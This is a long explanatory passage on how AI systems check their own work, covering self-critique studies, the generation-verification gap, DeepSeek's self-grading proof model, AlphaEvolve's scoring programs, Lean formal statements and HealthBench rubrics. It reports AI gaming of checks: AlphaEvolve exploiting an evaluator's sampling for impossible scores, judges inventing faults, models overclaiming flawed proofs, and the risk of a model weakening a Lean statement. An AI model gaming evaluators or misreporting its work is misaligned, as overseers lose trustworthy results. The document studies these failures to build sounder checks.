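On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it judged its own answers than when it gave its first answer and stopped. A separate measurement of its verdicts explains the collapse in graph colouring. GPT-4 accepted only 4% of the right colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were useless for choosing between them, and the loop threw away good answers and ended on worse ones. The verdicts were correct 72% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been correct 76% of the time, because 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong.

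The criticisms were poor too. In graph colouring, they often included connections that didn't exist. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and then marked it wrong. Even accurate explanations from the program added little to plain retrying, except in Blocksworld.

Stechly and colleagues doubted from the start that checking would be easier than solving for a language model. That idea comes from the theory of computation. They suspected that models mostly retrieve approximate matches from their training data, in which case the theory wouldn't apply. Their results fit this suspicion, but come from one early model prompted in one way.

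### Checking one step at a time

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from 2024 and got a very different result. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of the problems at the first attempt and 85.5% when it judged and revised its own plans, or 89.3% when it used the majority of five verdicts. It solved 91.5% when a perfect checker replaced its own verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

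Much of the gain came from the instructions for judging. The prompt contained the rules of Blocksworld and told the model to go through the moves in order, look up the conditions each move requires, check them, and write down the new arrangement. Suppose block A sits on block B, and the goal is to put B on A. A judge that follows the procedure rejects the plan "pick up B, put it on A" at the first move, because a hand can pick up only a block with nothing on top of it. A judge that looked only at the last move would conclude that the plan reaches the goal.

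Bohnet and colleagues removed these instructions piece by piece on a larger set of problems:

| Instructions for the judge | First attempt | After judging and revising |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of Blocksworld | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three steps for each move | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without the demand to verify every move | 56.1% | 57.5% |

So the same model could be a good judge or a nearly useless one, depending on a procedure that people had written. The rules of Blocksworld mattered less, presumably because it is a standard exercise and the model had learned them in training. For the 89.3% result, people also supplied eight example judgements, whose verdicts they had checked with a plan validator. Claude improved without such examples.

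Most of the remaining errors in judgement were false accepts, and false rejects were very rare. In graph colouring, by contrast, GPT-4's errors had mostly been false rejects.

A short program can judge every Blocksworld plan correctly. Bohnet and colleagues are mainly interested in tasks where such a program is harder to write, such as planning a trip or scheduling meetings, but they tested only formal planning problems with complete rules.

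### The generation-verification gap

A judge is useful to the extent that the answers it accepts are better than the answers the model gives without one. The generation-verification gap measures this difference. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a model *f* that writes answers and a judge *g*, which can be the same model:

gap(f, g) = J(f, weighted by g's verdicts) − J(f)

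Here J is the average quality of the answers. If each answer is either right or wrong and the judge either accepts or rejects it, the gap is the share of right answers among those accepted minus the share of right answers among all answers.

Take 100 answers to one question, of which 60 are right, and two possible judges:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right among accepted | Gap |
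|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 48 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 83% | 23 points |
| Judge B | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 60% | 0 |

Judges A and B both accept 80% of the right answers, but A accepts only 25% of the wrong ones, while B accepts 80%. Using B therefore means paying for extra requests and discarding a fifth of the answers without changing the proportion that are right.

A good judge can still produce a small gap, because if the model is already right 99% of the time, no judge can add more than one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the room for improvement, which for Judge A gives 23/40, or 57.5%.

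They measured both figures on school and competition mathematics, mostly with models not yet trained to follow instructions. The smallest models had no positive gap for almost every way of asking for a verdict, even though they got some of the problems right. For some ways of asking, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute.

A model can also train on the answers it has accepted. Song and colleagues found that the gap falls to about zero within a few rounds, after which further rounds bring no gain. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this as exponential decay towards a limit. In their equations, a larger initial gap leads to a better final model, and a better outside judge can raise the limit. However, they measure ability by how confident the model is in its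 answers, and a model can become more confident without becoming more correct.

### Judging oneself, a related model or an unrelated one

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on nine sets of problems. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. On average, the gain from verification was smallest when a model judged itself, somewhat larger within a family and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own answers, and they were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family.

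Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, which are extensively trained in reasoning, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A wrong answer from Qwen3 has usually passed one check by Qwen3 already, so a second check by the same model is unlikely to catch it.

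Lu and colleagues also found that the more a judge's own solutions resembled those of the model being judged, the more often it accepted that model's wrong answers. They interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, like people's tendency to overrate themselves. But shared mistakes would produce the same pattern without any bias. A judge that solves the problem again and compares the results accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake, regardless of the answer's style. These shared mistakes are the covariance in Ghanem's formula. Either way, the practical advice is to choose a judge that works differently from the model it judges.

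The advantage of unrelated judges may be smaller in practice than these averages suggest, because the averages include many pairs in which a strong model judges a weak one. The strong model helps partly because it knows more, and in those cases it would often be simpler to ask it for the answer.

Lu and colleagues' measure can also overstate how much a judge helps, because they pool all the questions before comparing accepted answers with all answers. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and half the questions are of each kind. A judge accepts every answer to an easy question and a random tenth of the answers to a hard one. Among all accepted answers 83% are right, compared with 50% before judging, an apparent gain of 33 points. But the judge can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on any question, and if the model retries each question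 until the judge accepts, it still gets 50%. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the gain for each question separately. Lu and colleagues did check their measure against real retrying, with up to ten attempts, and found a strong correlation, so their ranking of judges is probably sound even if the sizes of the gains are unreliable.

The type of problem also mattered, and judges helped most with mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku. Filling in a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Judges helped less with multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers). There is a shortcut for checking whether AB = C, although Lu and colleagues say none exists. Pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, this takes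 about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so ten repetitions almost certainly catch it. How easy an answer is to check therefore depends partly on whether the judge knows a method, and a person can supply one, as Bohnet and colleagues did for Blocksworld.

### Questions of fact

Checking their own answers helps models much less with questions of fact. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't work out whether "Canberra" is right by looking at it carefully. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on tests of general and specialist knowledge because, they say, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested also failed to improve themselves on questions that require recalling facts.

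This explanation is a little too strong, because people often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre found the same in language models in *The Future of Facts* (2026). They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to other facts, recognition survived better than recall.

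Newer commercial models show the same difference on real facts. Asked for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. Shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Using the formula for retrying, a model that is right half the time and has a judge with these rates would end up with 87% right answers:

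0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.87

That is probably too optimistic for a model that judges itself, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test. The wrong scores that GPT-5.4 produces itself are already plausible by its own judgment, so it would presumably accept more of them. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether it does.

The type of question helps reconcile the two sets of results. The knowledge tests that Lu and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so a model only has to recognize the right answer, and judging an answer is no easier than giving one.

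Recognition also has its own weakness when facts change. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question. The models gave only the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both answers when asked to judge them. Similarly, when judging answers about weekly pop charts, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between recognition and recall. A model checking invoices could easily approve either last year's tax rate or this year's if it has seen both.

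### A model trained to grade its own proofs

The best evidence for self-judging comes from mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and find the faults in them. Before this training, the proof-writing model showed a familiar tendency to claim that its proof was correct when it wrote and assessed the proof in the same response, even when a separate judge easily found flaws.

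The training needed a good deal of outside judgement at first. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs using the researchers' criteria, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or missing details, and 0 for a seriously flawed one. The researchers then trained a judge model to predict the grades.

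A judge could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing faults. So mathematicians also graded the judge's written analyses, and a second judge learned from those grades to check whether the reported faults were real. With its verdicts added to the reward, the average quality of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second judge also produced those two scores, so they aren't independent evidence of improvement.

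The proof-writing model then learned from both. Apart from a requirement on format, its reward was

0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed grade − proof's grade|) × quality of its self-assessment

With the highest possible quality of self-assessment, this works out as follows:

| Proof's grade | Grade the model claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
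| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under DeepSeek's formula, a model always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. This may explain why the result differs from that of Lu and colleagues, who found that training in reasoning made models worse at judging themselves. A reward for the right final answer does not directly encourage a model to admit that an answer is wrong. However, "the proof's grade" in DeepSeek's formula comes from the trained judge, so a model that agreed with the judge's mistakes would also get the reward.

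As the proofs got harder, grading by hand became slow, so the models did all the grading in the last two rounds of training. The judge analysed each new proof many times, and any faults it reported were checked separately. A proof got a low grade if enough analyses gave that grade and passed the check, and a 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. The researchers left out unclear cases. They report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' grades.

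For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best, until a proof passed all 64 analyses or 16 rounds were over. Mathematicians then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 analyses, and for the other problems it had usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

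This is a strong result because nobody gave the model reference solutions or verdicts while it worked on these problems. However, Shao and colleagues had already used experts to teach it what counts as a finished proof, and some of that is convention. For example, under their criteria a proof can't use a published result without proving it, although research mathematicians routinely do. In medicine, too, judges often apply criteria that experts have written.

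### What a model can judge unaided

A capable model can judge an answer without outside help when the question contains all the rules and the model can apply them one at a time. After training on expert grades, it can also judge less formal work, such as proofs, without an expert for each new problem. When checking facts, it can catch some errors in material it has partly learned, but it may also approve outdated answers.

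In the invoice example, a model without the rounding rule could reasonably accept both 0.09 and 0.10, which would make it no more useful than Judge B.

The model also can't tell by itself how well it judges. Song, Lu and their colleagues could calculate the gap only because they knew which answers were right. Anyone who wants to rely on self-judging for a new kind of task has to test it, like any other check, on a sample of the model's own answers known to be right or wrong.

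## Mathematics: an exact checker and a statement that people must get right

The judge that DeepSeek trained can only estimate whether a proof is right, but some mathematical claims can be checked exactly. If a model produces a large set of points that is supposed to have some property, a program can test the property and count the points. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can check every step. In both cases someone still has to tell the program what to check, and most of the problems arise at that step.

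### Searching with a scoring program

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, looks for mathematical objects by having a language model write programs that construct them. One of its first problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, each a list of coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. Any two points are in line with exactly one other point, so a program can check a set of 500 points by going through about 125,000 pairs. The check uses only whole numbers and is exact. FunSearch's large cap sets beat the best known bounds, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

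AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, runs this loop:

1. A person supplies a scoring program, the evaluator, and a few simple programs to start from.
2. A language model writes variations on the programs with the best scores.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The better programs become the starting point for the next round.

FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from the model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

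Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They mostly had the model write procedures that search for mathematical objects, instead of writing the objects themselves. Each procedure gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one call to the model can lead to millions of attempts by ordinary code that each take little compute. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

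A score of this kind usually bounds the answer from only one side. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. This proves that the maximum is at least 593. The best proven upper limit is 868, and finding more arrangements can't lower it.

### How the search exploited the evaluator

Many of the 67 problems are about continuous functions, which an evaluator can usually only sample. In the first one Georgiev and colleagues tried, the goal was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its area. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed highly irregular functions that exploited the evaluator's method of estimating areas and got impossibly high scores.

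The paper doesn't include those functions, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 100 evenly spaced points. If a curve has height 1 at and very near those points and 0 everywhere else, the evaluator will estimate its area as 1, although the true area is nearly 0. Few people would think of testing such a curve, but a search that keeps whatever scores well can find one.

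Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. They had used this restriction on several related problems and improved the known bounds. The restriction works because the evaluator can then calculate everything it needs without sampling. If the steps are 0.01 wide, the overlap between the function and its shifted copy changes linearly between consecutive multiples of 0.01. The smallest overlap for shifts between 0 and 1 must therefore occur at one of the 101 multiples of 0.01 in that range, and the evaluator can calculate the overlap at each of them.

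Conditions that must hold everywhere cause a similar problem. Suppose a function has to be positive between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

(x − 0.45)² − 0.001

is positive at all 11 points, but negative between about 0.418 and 0.482. A finer grid would catch this function and miss one with a narrower dip. For a polynomial, there are exact methods of counting how often it crosses zero in an interval, and these leave no gaps.

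Rounding can also make the evaluator return a wrong score. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 instead of 1, which is a serious error if the score depends on whether a number is positive. For a problem that depended on where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary arithmetic, which they call "leaky", to a slower one that stored numbers as exact fractions. For some related bounds on how densely spheres can be packed, they had to use exact fractions and extra digits.

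Exact evaluators slow down the search, so a reasonable compromise is to guide it with a fast check and apply a stricter one at the end. For a problem about polynomials on a circle, for example, Georgiev and colleagues checked the finished results at more points than they had used during the search. For a problem about overlapping triangles, they calculated areas with a geometry library and confirmed them separately by sampling points, which helps only if sampling doesn't share the library's weakness.

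They did accept an approximate result for the touching spheres. The evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, and rounding often kept the total from reaching exactly zero. They accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ because they could then prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Without such a proof, even a tiny tolerance is risky. In a blog post reproduced in Neon Vagabond's *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, lists "overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions" among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited.

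### An evaluator that knew better than its authors

In another case, a surprising score turned out to be right. The problem was about an inequality with two constants, for polynomials whose roots add up to zero. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which constants make the inequality hold, and they used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm this by finding polynomials that rule out all the others. AlphaEvolve could not rule out some constants that they had expected to fail.

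Their expectation was wrong, and part of it relied on an estimate that is exact only when all the roots have the same size. In the case that mattered, the roots are real numbers, and an odd number of real roots of the same size can't add up to zero. For example, five numbers that are each 1 or −1 always have an odd sum. Georgiev and colleagues had overlooked this, though they had stated the condition on the sum correctly in the problem. They proposed two sharper inequalities based on AlphaEvolve's results, and another mathematician later proved both.

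People can supply a standard without knowing everything that follows from it. In this case, they defined the problem correctly, and the search found a consequence they had missed.

### From many examples to a proof

An evaluator can test only a finite number of cases. For one group of problems, Georgiev and colleagues wanted constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers, so they scored each program on many large primes. High scores made a construction promising but didn't prove that it always works.

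They then asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for a formula for the size of each set and a proof. One construction in three dimensions has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this is 53, which a program can compare with an actual count. Agreement on several primes gave them some confidence in such formulas. In one case they wanted certainty, and they used another system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into Lean, which can check a proof for infinitely many primes at once. The proofs for four dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the authors checked them by hand.

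### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from definitions, earlier results and a few basic axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written.

Lean's checker provides a much stronger guarantee than a test suite. In the formula for repeated attempts, the share of wrong answers that pass, *f*, is practically zero. A Lean proof that a model finds on its ten-thousandth attempt is therefore as reliable as one it finds on its first.

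A few loopholes remain. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a checker has to reject any proof that depends on it. A model could also add an axiom that assumes the result, or redefine something so that the familiar statement has a new meaning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. The project addresses all three loopholes by allowing only Lean's three standard axioms and using separate tools, such as Comparator and SafeVerify, to guard against redefinitions. Lean's kernel can also have bugs, and its developers have fixed at least one that made a false proof possible.

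Models write many more valid proofs when they can run this check as they work. On 100 statements from the collection, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it had to write each proof without running anything, and 68% when it could use Lean and revise. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 26.5% to 62%. In the second setting, the models could also search files and run other commands, so the gain may not come entirely from the checker.

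### Two statements with unexpected meanings

Lean doesn't know what a mathematician meant to say. Its natural numbers begin at 0, and a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0 instead, so 0 − 1 = 0. Consider the claim that every natural number *n* satisfies

n − 1 + 1 = n

In Lean's natural numbers, 0 − 1 equals 0. The claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number *n* is therefore false in Lean, and a model could correctly disprove it. The equation holds for n = 3, where the left side is 2 + 1 = 3, but for n = 0 the left side is 0 + 1 = 1. An author who meant ordinary subtraction can require *n* to be at least 1, or use integers, which include negative numbers. The same convention can also make an absurd claim true, such as the claim that some number satisfies n − 1 = n, because 0 does in Lean's natural numbers.

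Division causes a similar problem. In Lean's natural numbers, 1/2 rounds down to 0, so 1/2 × 2 is 0, while with fractions it is 1. If a problem statement doesn't specify the type of number, Lean may accept either answer for 1/2 × 2, depending on which type the solver uses. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures prevent this by fixing the type before anyone fills in the answer.

A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, Lean accepts a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square. No such prime exists, because any even number greater than 2 is divisible by 2 as well as by 1 and itself. Assuming that one exists therefore leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the number is a perfect square. Lean would also accept a proof that no even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square.

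A contributor to Formal Conjectures mistakenly defined a polynomial with only odd coefficients as one whose coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every *i*. In Lean, x + 1 also has a coefficient for x², x³ and every higher power, and these are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so a model could have proved anything about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" in a few lines. The corrected definition only requires the coefficients up to the polynomial's highest power to be odd.

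### Easy solutions to open problems

A website collects the hundreds of mathematical problems that Paul Erdős left behind, several of which have had faulty statements. Problem 728 concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *a*. The question was whether *a* and *b* can both be larger than a fixed fraction of *n* while a + b exceeds *n* by more than a given multiple of log n.

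As written, this was trivial. If b = n, both products equal a! · n!, so the first divides the second however large *a* is. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than *n* plus a somewhat larger multiple of log n. This rules out b = n when *n* is large, because *a* would have to be both smaller than a multiple of log n and larger than a fraction of *n*.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a first proof that settled one version of the problem, though it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that version. GPT-5.2 Pro then found an argument for a clarified version, and the proof system Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof on 6 January 2026. The second proof was the first widely recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own, with no earlier human solution known.

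Some errors come from conventions that every specialist knows and that therefore go unstated. One problem by the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets of numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some sum of a number from each set must be composite (not prime). Green's question was about large *N*, but the Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets contain only the number 1, so the only sum is 2, which is prime.

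Other mistakes in formal statements come from copying. Erdős Problem 918 is about colouring an infinite network so that linked points have different colours. It asks for a network in which every part of a certain size needs at most a certain infinite number of colours. One of the original papers includes "at most", but another omits it, and a draft Lean version required exactly that number. This version is trivially impossible if a part may leave out links, because a part with no links needs only one colour. AlphaProof also found a trivial solution to the version in which each part must keep all the links between its points.

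In these cases, an unexpectedly easy solution led people to recheck the statement. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures now look for such solutions deliberately. They run AlphaProof and other systems on the whole collection, trying to prove and disprove each statement, and inspect the results by hand. They mostly find faulty statements. As with FrontierMath, the models help repair the check, while people decide how the problem should have been stated.

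An unintended condition doesn't always spoil a proof. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 had an extra one, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the result held without it. Anyone can test this by deleting the condition and running Lean again.

### How often statements are wrong

By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 faulty statements in the collection:

| Cause of the error | Share |
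|---|---|
| The Lean version misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition | 48% |
| The author misunderstood how Lean treats numbers or operations, as with the odd coefficients | 35% |
| The source relied on an unstated convention, as in Green's problem | 8% |
| Someone had changed the problem when repeating it, as with Problem 918 | 5% |
| The author misplaced brackets or made another error of syntax | 3% |
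| The source itself was mathematically wrong, as with Problem 728 | 0.3% |

About 87% of the errors therefore arose in translation, but this figure covers only the errors that somebody noticed. A faulty statement that is as hard as the real problem produces no suspicious proof, so it can remain in the collection for a long time.

An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements gives a better idea of the error rate. It found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, which is the only one of these errors that could give a model undeserved credit.

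The Wilson formula gives a range of about 9% to 22% for the true error rate, if the audit found every error. The rate for research problems could be higher, because only 50 of the 100 statements were research results. The rest were textbook facts and simple tests, which are easier to state correctly. Most recent contributors use AI tools to write their statements, and people who know both Lean and the subject then review the statements. The 14% is therefore an error rate after human review, for statements written by a mix of people and models. Unreviewed translations by a model would probably have a higher error rate.

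### Translating proofs and translating statements

In automatic formalisation, a model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. Translated proofs are much easier to check than translated statements. If the statement is fixed, Lean rejects any proof with a gap, and the model can keep trying. But when the model translates the statement itself, Lean can only confirm that the result is grammatical.

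Models have become good at the first task. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated the proofs of seven theorems from two recent research papers into about 27,000 lines of Lean, without leaving any `sorry`. *LeanMarathon* argues that such proofs are needed because only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems that DeepMind reviewed were "meaningfully correct". Lean would certainly expose the candidates with broken arguments, but it would not detect that a valid proof answers a different question from the one intended.

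A model can also write the formal statement. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), AxiomProver received an open problem in ordinary language and a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. It produced one file with the statement and another with the proof. This suggests that a person doesn't have to write the formal standard, though people had supplied a precise description and chosen a problem that Lean's existing library could express. To trust the result, a mathematician can skip the proof but still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

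In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the model that found ten new results also formalised each argument in Lean. If one model writes both the argument and its Lean version, it may misread the problem the same way in both. A model that can edit the statement can also make a difficult proof easier by weakening the statement.

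Settling the statement before anyone writes the proof prevents this, because nobody can then fit the statement to the proof. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, formal proofs confirmed both, using statements that were already in Formal Conjectures. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, also uses the collection's statement, changing only details such as notation and imported files.

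### Auditing definitions

A Lean statement may be one line long and depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes its meaning. Sometimes the name of a definition is misleading. Erdős Problem 274 is about dividing a group, a kind of algebraic system, into separate pieces that together contain every element. The first Lean version used the library definition `Partition`, but for subgroups this only requires that the pieces *generate* the whole group. For example, the even numbers and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, since 3 − 2 = 1 and every integer is a multiple of 1, but neither set contains 1.

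The main defence against wrong definitions is to prove simple facts that should follow from them. A contributor who defines polynomials with odd coefficients can add a test that x + 1 is one of them. Nobody could have proved this under the faulty definition. Formal Conjectures has 2,144 such tests and 608 general facts about its definitions, together more than a third of the collection. Contributors also add special cases with known answers. If a model disproves one of these, the definition is probably wrong.

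These tests can miss errors, just as software tests can, so reviewers also compare each statement with its source. They use language models to flag possible differences, but people decide whether the two match.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI added Lean proofs for many of the results and said it would add more. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

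OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI said it had found the problem in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. A company representative said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification.

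Lean is very good at catching sign errors. But OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the problems were in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A Lean proof can't show that a statement or its hypotheses are the intended ones, so mathematicians still have to read both, even when a result has been formalised.

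The results without Lean proofs are a bigger worry. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even informal checks that rarely pass a wrong proof could have passed several in roughly 4,000 attempts. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

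### Proving that programs are correct

Proof checkers can also establish facts about software. F* is a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and a guide on its website begins with a function called `rev`, which reverses a list. A person writes the function and a claim about it, namely that reversing a list twice gives back the original list:

`rev (rev l) == l`

An agent then has to write the proof. The checker accepts or rejects it automatically, so nobody needs to read it.

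The guide still recommends an audit, in which someone checks that the agent didn't change the function or the claim, and that the proof doesn't use `assume` or `admit`, which tell the checker to accept something without proof. They should also check that `rev` is the intended function, for instance by proving that it turns [1;2;3] into [3;2;1].

That last check is necessary because the claim is also true of a function that returns every list unchanged. The example with three items rules out that function, but not one that only swaps the first and last items, which also gives [3;2;1] and restores any list when used twice. The swapping function fails on four items, where it turns [1;2;3;4] into [4;2;3;1]. A complete specification, which only a function that reverses lists can satisfy, would say that in any list of *n* items, the item in position *i* moves to position *n* + 1 − *i*.

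The method also works on large projects. In one, agents wrote a change of 253 commits across hundreds of files. Experts had already written detailed specifications for the parts involved, and the checker confirmed that the new code met them. The specifications didn't cover speed, so the developers measured that separately. According to the guide, whoever sets up such a task must know what they want to prove and be able to state it in the formal language.

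## Medicine and research judgement: criteria written by experts

Much useful work can't be stated in a formal language. When a patient asks whether a symptom is serious, the answer can't be run as code or checked as a proof. Ferguson had the same problem with his plots and looked at every one himself, but doctors don't have time to read every answer a loop produces. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write once for a task. A model can then read any number of answers and decide which criteria each one meets.

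### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the main example in medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, for which physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do.

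For example, suppose somebody has had chest pain for an hour and asks which antacid to take. Physicians might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | One model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +7 | met |
| Lists other warning signs, such as breathlessness | +5 | not met |
| Says the pain is probably just heartburn | −8 | met |

An answer "meets" a negative criterion by doing the harmful thing. HealthBench adds up the points of all the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the most points an answer could earn, a formula that *EvoRubrics* (2026) also uses:

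score = (7 − 8) / (7 + 5) = −1/12, or about −0.08

By HealthBench's standard, this answer is worse than one that meets none of the criteria, which would score 0. The reassurance may stop the user from calling the ambulance that the answer recommends, which could justify a score that otherwise seems harsh. With −6 points for the reassurance, the same answer would score +0.08. The point values therefore reflect a medical judgement about whether the recommendation or the reassurance matters more.

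Some training methods use a different formula, which also gives credit for penalties that the answer avoids. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives this answer 7/20, or 0.35, and the answer that meets no criteria 8/20, or 0.40. Both formulas rank the answers to a single question in the same order, but the credit for avoided penalties can make their averages over many questions differ.

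### Comparing the grader with physicians

GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. To test it, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for 34 general criteria, which several physicians had already confirmed as important. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one answer.

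Simple agreement is a poor measure here. The physicians' verdict was "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts. OpenAI's measure, macro F1, avoids this problem by scoring the two verdicts separately and averaging the results. For each verdict,

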